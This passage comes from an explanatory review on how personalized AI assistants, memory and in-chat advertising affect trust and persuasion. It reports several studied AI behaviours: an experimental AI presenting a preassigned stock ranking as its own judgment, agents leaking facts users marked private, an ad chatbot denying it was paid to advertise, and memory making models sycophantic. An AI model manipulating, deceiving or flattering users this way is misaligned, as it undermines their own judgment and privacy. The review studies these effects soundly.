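| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, tailored to background | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored to background | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The assistant with neither tailoring nor warmth lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. After adjustment for differences between participants, tailoring alone reduced this effect by 7.6 points and warmth alone by 7.7, both statistically significant. With both cues together, the effect was 3.6 points smaller than with neither, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining the cues therefore at most offset the reductions seen with each one alone.

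Decisions hardly differed between the groups. Of the 72 people who used the neutral, tailored assistant, 39 abandoned the experts' budget, but people who used the untailored assistant did so at least as often. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed the changes to tailoring.

Participants mostly moved in the direction the assistant argued for, since only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected the budget later approved it. However, the experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds just from being asked twice. The assistant never told people to reject the budget, but the researchers count a rejection as reliance because the assistant had argued that the budget was too high.

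Trust doesn't explain the results either, since neither cue significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. People who said they knew a lot about AI rated it less honest and more biased, yet they were more likely to end up rejecting the budget.

Yazan and colleagues suggest several untested explanations for why the cues backfired. Praise and personal references may have signaled an attempt to persuade. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The analogies added about 21 words to each answer without adding information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. Personal references may also have suited a warm manner but clashed with a neutral one, which would explain why the two cues worked better together than apart.

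### Three stocks and a personal argument

In Rahman and colleagues' stock-ranking experiment, personalization changed what people chose. The 240 participants, Americans with some stock market experience, ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments before and after talking to the AI. The software chose the AI's ranking without regard to the participant's own, but the AI presented it as its own judgment.

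For context-based personalization, the AI had to tie every reply to at least one fact about the person's life, such as their job, age, income or household. It also used their values to decide what to emphasize. For style-based personalization, it matched its tone, punctuation and reply length to their personality. The table shows how many people in each group changed their ranking afterwards, calculated from the published totals.

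| Version of the AI | People who changed their ranking |
|---|---|
| No personalization | 16 of 60 |
| Personal style only | 26 of 60 |
| Personal context only | 33 of 60 |
| Both | 38 of 60 |

Of the 120 people who received context-based personalization, 71 (59.2%) changed their ranking, compared with 42 of the 120 (35.0%) who did not receive it. With style-based personalization, 64 people changed their ranking, compared with 49 without it, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

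To measure whether people moved toward the AI's ranking, the researchers added up how many places each stock was from its position in that ranking. The total ranges from 0, when the rankings are identical, to 4. For example, if a person ranks the companies B, A, C and the AI ranks them A, B, C, two stocks are one place off and the total is 2. On average, people moved 1.48 places closer to the AI's ranking with personal context and 0.98 without it. Style made no difference to this measure (1.22 with it and 1.25 without), so if it led some people to reconsider, it didn't draw them toward the AI's ranking.

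Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. These ratings shifted by about 27 points toward the AI's favorite and away from its last choice, with or without personal context. The personal argument therefore changed how people ranked the stocks but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to buy them. No money was at stake in either measure.

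People rated the AI similarly with and without personal context, both on the quality of its replies (5.86 and 5.92 out of 7) and on the correctness of its ranking (5.42 and 5.38). Trust, perceived intelligence, likeability and willingness to use it again did not differ significantly. Small effects are still possible, especially on likeability, which was slightly lower with personal context. But people who received the personal arguments said the AI had influenced them more (5.20, compared with 4.46).

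### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. Among people in Yazan and colleagues' study who initially approved, 83 of 150 (55%) switched after talking to a tailored assistant, and 83 of 141 (59%) switched after talking to an untailored one. Those counts are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 8 percentage points from tailoring. Rahman and colleagues found an increase of 24 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 36. The measures differ, since one counts switches toward the assistant's view and the other counts any change of ranking, but the results still conflict on whether tailoring increased switching.

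Participants clearly noticed the tailoring in both experiments. Both studies asked people to rate on a seven-point scale whether the AI had used information about them. Tailoring raised the average rating from 3.87 to 5.63 in the flood experiment and from 3.39 to 5.57 in the stock experiment.

The assistants differed in how they brought up personal information. Yazan and colleagues' assistant announced the tailoring and then gave an analogy. Rahman and colleagues' AI used a personal fact as part of its argument. If Ruth were a nurse, the first kind of assistant might offer to explain savings accounts based on her background in nursing, and then compare easy access to a well-stocked supply cupboard. The second kind would say that her costs have been hard to predict since the divorce, so she may need the money at short notice. The first reply is like White's email to the action movie fan, which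 showed what the sender knew without explaining why it mattered.

The relevance of the facts may therefore matter more than how openly the assistant uses them. Age and income are relevant to a long-term investment, while a hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget. As indirect support, Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI's advice in two of three tasks when its explanations matched their own decision criteria. But nobody has compared relevant and irrelevant personal facts within the same decision, so this explanation is untested too.

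Other differences could also account for the conflict. Tailoring may have had less room to increase the flood assistant's influence, because most approvers switched even without it. The assistant was also contradicting experts about an imaginary city where nobody had a stake, while Rahman and colleagues' participants were experienced investors with views of their own.

The studies also differ in what counts as an untailored AI. In the stock experiment, every version of the AI received the person's initial ranking and the reasons for it, which is very similar to information that Hackenburg and colleagues counted as personalization. Rahman and colleagues therefore measured what facts about someone's life add when the AI already has that person's views and reasons. In politics, those facts may add little because they seldom give anyone a new reason to support a policy. Ruth's question is closer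 to the choice between stocks, since the better account for her depends partly on her circumstances.

### What people say about an assistant and what they do

As in the stock experiment, ratings and decisions diverged in *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 360 people in the EU and UK were asked to chat for three minutes with a bot collecting for an invented wildlife charity. The bot had one of eight personalities, each combining optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional traits. Afterwards, people said how much of an imaginary €10 they would give.

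People found the pessimistic bots less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones, and felt worse after talking to them. Yet they tended to donate slightly more when the bot was pessimistic. The difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), and donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities overall. Still, if trust determined how much people gave, one would expect pessimism to reduce donations, and it clearly didn't. People may have given in order to feel better, but the experiment didn't test this.

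People who trusted the bot more tended to donate more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. This correlation can mislead a designer, because a change that lowers trust may also affect donations in some other way. The experiment varied the bots' personalities but did not fit them to each user, so it is evidence about the gap between ratings and decisions, not about personalization.

Rahman and colleagues cite similar results from other experiments. In one, people liked a system more when its style matched their personality, but were no more persuaded by it. In another, people rated models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, although those models changed their opinions the least. People who already agree with a model can't move much closer to its view, which helps explain this result. In a third, people felt more emotional trust in the financial adviser that gave the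 worse advice.

Researchers therefore can't tell whether a message works just by asking people what they think of it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can think better of a message without changing their attitudes. For the same reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of AI that adapts to people without telling them, treats how persuasive a message seems and how far attitudes move as separate outcomes. Self-reports may also miss effects other than persuasion. In the Google DeepMind trial, memory may have led people to disclose more without their reporting it.

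This means that a company can't treat good ratings as evidence that its assistant doesn't influence people's choices. Complaints that the assistant is creepy show that users are unhappy, but not that it has influenced their choices.

### Whether unease could serve as a warning

Unease would be a useful warning if people felt it mainly when an assistant was influencing them, and if it made them more careful. Neither Yazan nor Rahman and their colleagues measured unease, so their experiments can't test this directly, but the results give reason to doubt that unease works this way.

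An assistant can influence people without any personal cue. In the flood experiment, the neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts most, and 41 of 68 approvers switched after talking to it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, simply instructing the model to provide facts increased its influence far more than personalization did. People who rely on feeling that the assistant knows too much about them would have no warning in either case.

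People can also feel uneasy about personalization that has little influence on them. A user may find it creepy to see her name at the top of every reply, although nobody has shown that this changes which advice she follows. If she concludes that the assistant is manipulating her, she may reject a good recommendation.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references in the flood experiment may have made people suspicious. If so, the suspicion partly protected their confidence in the experts, but it had no detectable effect on how many abandoned the experts' budget, which is the more important outcome.

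A more specific suspicion may work better against persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT spent three rounds of conversation trying to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Those people suspected the assistant of pushing them toward a particular view. Ruth could be uneasy that an assistant remembers her divorce without ever wondering whether somebody profits from the account it recommends. Suspicion can also do harm. ChatGPT was arguing for the view most economists hold, and people who distrusted it were more likely to keep their misconceptions.

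### Influence that people notice but do not resist

Rahman and colleagues argue that people can recognize influence without resisting it. Their participants noticed the personal arguments and said they felt more influenced, but still moved toward the AI's ranking. Those who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest, yet judged its ranking less correct than other participants did.

These results don't quite show people giving in to advice they thought was wrong. People who started further from the advice had more room to move, but they closed about the same share of the gap as people who started nearer. Those who moved may have been convinced, and the low ratings for correctness may have come mostly from those who didn't move. The published correlations combine both groups.

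Participants rated the AI's influence only after they had given their final ranking. Someone who changed her ranking after hearing an argument, and then said the argument had influenced her, was reporting what happened. She may not have seen that influence as something to resist. To find out whether noticing the AI's influence helps people resist it, researchers would have to ask some participants before the final ranking whether the AI was steering them, and see whether they changed their rankings less than participants who weren't asked.

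Knowledge of the subject may protect people better than awareness of influence. Participants with less investment experience felt more influenced than the others (5.14 vs. 4.29) and gained more confidence from the conversation. They also changed their rankings more often (52% vs. 39%), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The analysis was exploratory, and personalization did not have a reliably larger effect on the less experienced group.

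There is a good case that this influence wasn't manipulation. The AI worked from the same market data participants could see, reminded them the decision was theirs, and never asked them to change their ranking. All three stocks were defensible choices. If a cautious investor hears that one company has steadier earnings and moves it up her list, that is legitimate persuasion, because she has used her own judgment.

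But participants didn't know that the software had picked the AI's ranking in advance. If it had assigned the opposite order, the AI would have used the same age, income and household to argue for that order. A participant who recognized her own circumstances in the argument could reasonably have thought that the AI had worked out which stocks suited her, when it had only worked out how to make a given ranking sound suitable. Noticing the personal facts was therefore not enough to reveal how the influence worked.

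The experiment comes close to fitting several accounts of manipulation because part of the influence was hidden, the AI gave a false impression of its purpose, and its instructions were written without regard to whether the ranking suited the person. The researchers had good reason to design it that way and told participants the truth afterwards, but a company that did the same to sell investments would not have that justification.

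The remark about Ruth's divorce can be judged in the same way. It gives her a reason she can check. But an assistant promoting the fixed account could also have used the divorce, by saying that after so much upheaval she would be glad to have some savings she couldn't touch. If the assistant would have mentioned the divorce whichever account it was promoting, she can't tell from the mention whether it considered her interests. She would still have to decide whether the reason was good.

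## Whether disclosure and user control prevent distrust

If Ruth can't tell from a reply why her assistant mentioned her divorce, the company could show her what the assistant has stored, say when an answer uses that information, and let her correct or delete it. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that companies tell users whether a chatbot will adapt to them, ask for consent first, and let users delete memories. Such measures might make people more comfortable with a personalized assistant or protect them from it, but they can do one without the other, and most of the evidence is about comfort.

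### Facebook's new privacy controls

The best-known field evidence came about by accident. In spring 2010, an American charity that helps girls in East Africa stay in school was testing Facebook ads aimed at graduates of 20 colleges and fans of 19 celebrities. Some ads named the college or celebrity, for example by telling people that, as fans of a certain star, they knew strong women mattered. Other ads showed the same groups the same message without the name.

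*Social Networks, Personalized Advertising and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2013; published in a marketing journal in 2014) compared ad clicks in the two and a half weeks before and after Facebook changed its privacy settings. Facebook made the change halfway through the test, after heavy criticism. It replaced more than 170 options with one simple control, stopped requiring users to make their friends and connections visible to everyone, and let them block outside apps from their data with a single click. Advertisers could still target and personalize ads as before.

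Before the change, the ads that named a college or celebrity did somewhat worse than the others. Afterwards they did better, and Tucker concludes that people were nearly twice as likely to click on them, an estimated increase of about 0.02 percentage points. Clicks on the ads without names did not change significantly. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the ads reached 1.2 million people but drew only 1,995 clicks, and the manuscript gives the personalized ads' starting click rate as 0.023% in one place and 0.007% in another.

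The improvement was larger for ads that mentioned a little-known celebrity or a small college, which fits the idea that control reduces reactance to very personal messages. But every user got the new settings at once, so there was no comparison group. Tucker adjusted for news coverage and for searches about Facebook and privacy, but she acknowledges the result may also reflect greater trust in the company.

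She therefore also ran an online experiment. She asked 178 people where they had gone to high school, then showed them a discount ad on a mock social network. The ad mentioned either the school or only its state. Some people read that the site had been praised for the control it gave users, and others that it had been criticized for giving them too little. Naming the school raised reactance, measured on a seven-point scale, by about 0.95 points when the site had been criticized, but by only about 0.15 when it had been praised.

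Reading that the site gave its users control was enough to make people in this experiment less resistant to the same personal detail, even though none of them changed a privacy setting. The changes at Facebook were more substantial, since users could now hide information from strangers and outside apps. But the new settings did not affect how advertisers used personal data, and Facebook didn't disclose whether the people who saw the ads had changed any of those settings.

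Giving users control can make them more receptive to personalization without protecting them from it. For example, a user might delete a saved memory about her divorce and then examine the assistant's next recommendation less carefully, even though its summary of her past chats still mentions the divorce.

### An agent that asks before sending

Control matters more when an assistant acts for its user, because the action may be hard to undo. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more results from the experiment in which an AI agent spoke for 450 people in a simulated group chat. Each person listed three facts the agent could share and three to keep from the others in the chat. Some agents received all six facts, some only the three shareable ones, and some none.

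The researchers also varied how freely the agents could act. Some needed the person's approval for every message, some sent every message without asking, and some asked only when the software detected something sensitive. The table shows the differences between agents that had all six facts and agents that had none. These differences are in points on seven-point scales and were calculated from the published estimates.

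| How the agent sent messages | Effect on privacy concern | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for approval every time | +2.07 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Asked only if it detected something sensitive | +0.24 | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| Never asked | +1.21 | −0.74 | −0.71 |

Giving the agent all six facts raised concern and reduced trust much less when it asked for approval only on sensitive messages. Among people whose agent had all six facts, those who approved only sensitive messages were less concerned than those who approved every message (by 0.79 points) and trusted the agent more (by 0.49). The researchers suggest that people get tired of approving every message and prefer to step in when it matters. How freely the agent acted made no significant difference to whether people wanted to use it.

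However, more than half of the narrowing in privacy concern came from higher concern about the agents that had no personal information. With those agents, people were about a point more concerned when the agent asked only about sensitive messages than when they approved every one. They had given up some control for little benefit, since the agent had no personal information to reveal. The small effect in the middle row therefore only partly reflects lower concern about agents that did have personal information.

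Withholding the private facts from the agent also reduced distrust. When people approved every message, they were less concerned about agents given only the three shareable facts than about agents given all six (by 1.39 points), trusted them more (by 0.88), and were more willing to use them (by 1.10). People seem to have objected to the leaks more than to personalization itself. Participants had marked which facts were private, but a real assistant would often have to work that out.

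Approval also protected people less than they might have assumed. All 150 agents with full information revealed at least one fact that the person had just asked to keep private, but 37% of these people said the messages contained nothing sensitive. Among the 50 who had to approve every message, only 31 noticed anything sensitive, though some of the others may have seen the fact and no longer minded. Control helped when people saw the problem. Of the 65 who noticed and had a chance to edit, 58 removed at least one private item.

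The personal agents that companies launched in 2026 make this choice more pressing, because they act unprompted through users' connected accounts. Asking only at risky moments is an attractive compromise, since an agent that asks about everything saves little work. But the researchers replaced 14 participants whose warnings had not worked as intended, so they tested a more reliable warning system than people would get in practice. Users who rely on warnings may pay less attention when one fails to appear.

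The experiment was also limited to leaks to other people and didn't test whether an agent steers its own user. If Ruth's agent asks her to confirm a $5,000 transfer, she can stop it, but she can't tell from the request why the agent picked that account.

### Advertising inside a chatbot's answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), also known as *Ads that Talk Back*, tested whether people notice when someone has paid for part of an answer. The researchers built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, chose a relevant product and worked it into the reply. They told the 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each participant used a version with no ads, one with unlabeled ads, or one with a small "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an ad.

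Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realized that these were ads. Some thought the chatbot mentioned a company because it was popular. Others mistook the links for references and found the answers more credible because of them. In one case, the chatbot wrote a teacher's cover letter that credited Canva, a design service, with helping to create classroom materials, so the applicant would be repeating the ad as a claim about herself.

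The label did not work well. About half of the people shown it did not notice it, and at most four clicked on it to see what the chatbot had inferred about them. One who did found it creepy that the chatbot had stored so much, "even up to my character traits". About 18 people asked the chatbot itself about the ads or told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

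On average, people who used GPT-4o with unlabeled ads rated its answers as more credible and helpful than people who used it without ads did. The labeled version scored lower than the unlabeled one. Once the researchers raised the subject of advertising, many participants described it as manipulative or intrusive, and some who discovered the label felt tricked. A company that labels its ads clearly may therefore be trusted less than a competitor that is less open about them.

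Each group in the study had only about 30 people. The study also did not compare personalized ads with ordinary ones, so it can't show what effect the personal information had. It put ads in every answer where one was even remotely relevant, which made them easier to notice than occasional ads would be. It does show that a small label is not enough to tell people which part of an answer an advertiser paid for.

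### How chats and memories now shape ads

Since then, assistants have begun to carry real ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a US test that began on February 9, 2026, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries by October 21.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system always considers the current conversation when choosing ads. If a user has ad personalization turned on, it may also use her past chats, memories and responses to earlier ads. The assistant's personalized replies can influence the choice too. For example, if a user asks about savings and the assistant mentions her divorce in its answer, that answer can help determine which ad appears below it.

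OpenAI places ads outside the answer and labels them, unlike the chatbot Tang and colleagues built. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems and don't influence what ChatGPT writes. By default, the model has no access to information about which ad the user sees. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not chats or memories. Ads don't appear near sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics, but it is unclear from the page whether divorce counts. Some financial companies can advertise, so Ruth could see an ad for a savings account below advice about savings accounts.

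Users can turn off the use of past chats and memory for ads, ask why they are seeing an ad, or delete the data collected about their ads. If they turn off personalization, they still see ads based on the current conversation. To avoid ads, they can pay for a higher plan or accept lower limits on the free plan. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

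Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's interactions with its assistant to personalize ads and other content in most regions from December 16, 2025. Meta excludes some sensitive subjects from ads, such as trade union membership, and uses WhatsApp conversations with the assistant in its other products only if people have linked their accounts. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reported that users could not opt out. Two people who tell an assistant the same thing can therefore have different control over how it affects their ads.

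In late March 2026, after about six weeks of testing, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. It did not say what those metrics were. The report is some evidence that the ads did not drive users away, but steady trust would not show whether the ads changed what people bought or whether people knew that memories had helped select the ads.

### What the companies promise about memory and influence

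A promise to keep ads out of answers doesn't settle how the assistant should use a person's history in them. The companies are mostly general about when it should use stored information. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive facts unless asked, although the entries Dash and colleagues examined suggest that this training often fails. Google says Gemini checks whether personal data could help with an answer, and Woodward adds that Gemini is meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. Anthropic lets Claude search old conversations when they are relevant.

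The assistants also differ in how openly they show what information they used. Claude's visible searches are easier to check than ChatGPT's partial list of sources or Gemini's explanations.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out their rules on influence in separate documents. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users toward its own agenda, including by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, and treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, covers harmful manipulation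 as a danger of very capable models that could change beliefs and behavior on a large scale.

The threshold in Google's framework is far above anything that could happen to Ruth's $5,000, though the framework isn't meant for ordinary conversation. Anthropic's rule is easier to apply to her case. The assistant could comfortably explain that it mentioned her divorce because her costs had become hard to predict, but it would have more trouble justifying a mention that offered only sympathy.

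These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. In tests by Jain and colleagues, memory profiles made some models more sycophantic.

### Naming a remembered fact or using it silently

Even an assistant that follows its rules has to decide whether to say that it is using something it remembers. It could tell Ruth, "You mentioned in March that your costs had been unpredictable since the divorce." It could also recommend easy access because of the divorce without saying so.

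Some evidence suggests that personalization is more likely to unsettle people when it is open about using their information. People felt more strongly that Cox and colleagues' chatbot was collecting too much about them when it quoted their earlier words. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people did not find subtly personalized chatbots noticeably creepier than one with no personal information. A company that judged its assistant only by complaints would therefore have a reason not to disclose what personal information the assistant uses.

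An assistant can often use a remembered fact without mentioning it and do no harm. A user who has said she is vegetarian probably doesn't need a reminder with every recipe, because she can see whether it contains meat. It is much harder for Ruth to see that the assistant's memory of her divorce has affected its advice about savings. If her costs have settled down since March, that advice rests on an outdated fact that she has no opportunity to correct.

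An assistant should therefore be more willing to mention a fact about the user when it changes the recommendation and the user couldn't easily guess that it did. Letting the user check the advice is worth some awkwardness, which the assistant can reduce by mentioning only what matters for the question. For example, it could say that easy access is better if the user's costs are still hard to predict, and explain where that assumption came from if asked. This wording also invites the user to say that things have changed.

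Explanations may work better in the conversation itself than behind a link. In Tang and colleagues' study, hardly anyone clicked on the "Sponsored" label, but far more people asked the chatbot. The explanations would have to be accurate, though. When Willison asked ChatGPT why it had put his town's name in a picture, he got a plausible answer that he couldn't verify. A company could avoid this problem by having the assistant answer from a record of what the software retrieved.

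Naming a fact is also a limited safeguard. In Rahman and colleagues' stock experiment, the AI openly used facts about people's lives, but this did not reveal that its ranking was unrelated to those facts. A company with a financial interest in one of Ruth's accounts needs to disclose that interest, even if it also tells her where it learned about the divorce.

### Viewing, limiting and deleting memories

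Xu and colleagues sort the existing controls by how much they cover. Users can switch memory off, but they then lose the facts they wanted the assistant to keep. They can delete individual entries, but first they have to find out what the assistant has saved. They can also use a temporary chat, which does not add to memory, but they have to choose it at the start, so it doesn't help someone who realizes halfway through that she has said too much.

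Letting people see what an assistant has stored seems to improve their opinion of it. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people thought less of a chatbot with memory if they couldn't see its memories and more of it if they could. Some users described an unpleasant surprise on reading their entries, but people can dislike an entry and still be glad they could find it. The study's result, like Tucker's finding on reactance, is about opinions.

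Xu and colleagues built a system called FENCE to deal with information that people have already shared. Users choose which of 15 categories of information the assistant should not remember. The researchers based these categories on incidents people had reported to them. When a conversation contains something from a chosen category, the assistant can still use it to answer but keeps the conversation out of memory. Users set the rule once, can make exceptions, and don't have to check for new entries after every chat.

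Fifteen people tried FENCE and also managed memories in the usual way, by deleting them afterwards. They said FENCE was easier to use and more trustworthy, and that they better understood what the assistant would remember and why. This early result is promising, but the group was very small, and all 15 had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they were more likely than most people to appreciate such a system. Their impressions also can't show how often FENCE would miss a sensitive remark in everyday use.

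The Future of Privacy Forum proposes further measures but reports no user tests of them. These include limits on how long companies keep data, stricter defaults for sensitive subjects, and processing on the user's own device to keep some information from leaving it. The Forum also recommends that companies be open about how personalization supports their advertising, and that they test their own controls to make sure a chatbot has deleted a memory rather than temporarily suppressed it. Checking this matters because assistants can store more than they show users, as Jarin and colleagues found.

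The tests of these controls mostly measured how people felt about a system. Researchers could test whether control protects people's choices by giving all participants the same biased recommendation and letting only some of them view and edit the assistant's memories. If those participants followed the recommendation more often than the others, the control would have made them easier to steer, but if they followed it less often, it would have helped them notice that something was wrong.

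Even a control that worked perfectly would leave Ruth with a difficult choice. She could tell the assistant never to remember anything about her family, and it would not bring up her divorce when she asked about savings. But unless she mentioned the divorce again, the assistant also could not consider it when recommending an account, even though it made an easy-access account better for her.
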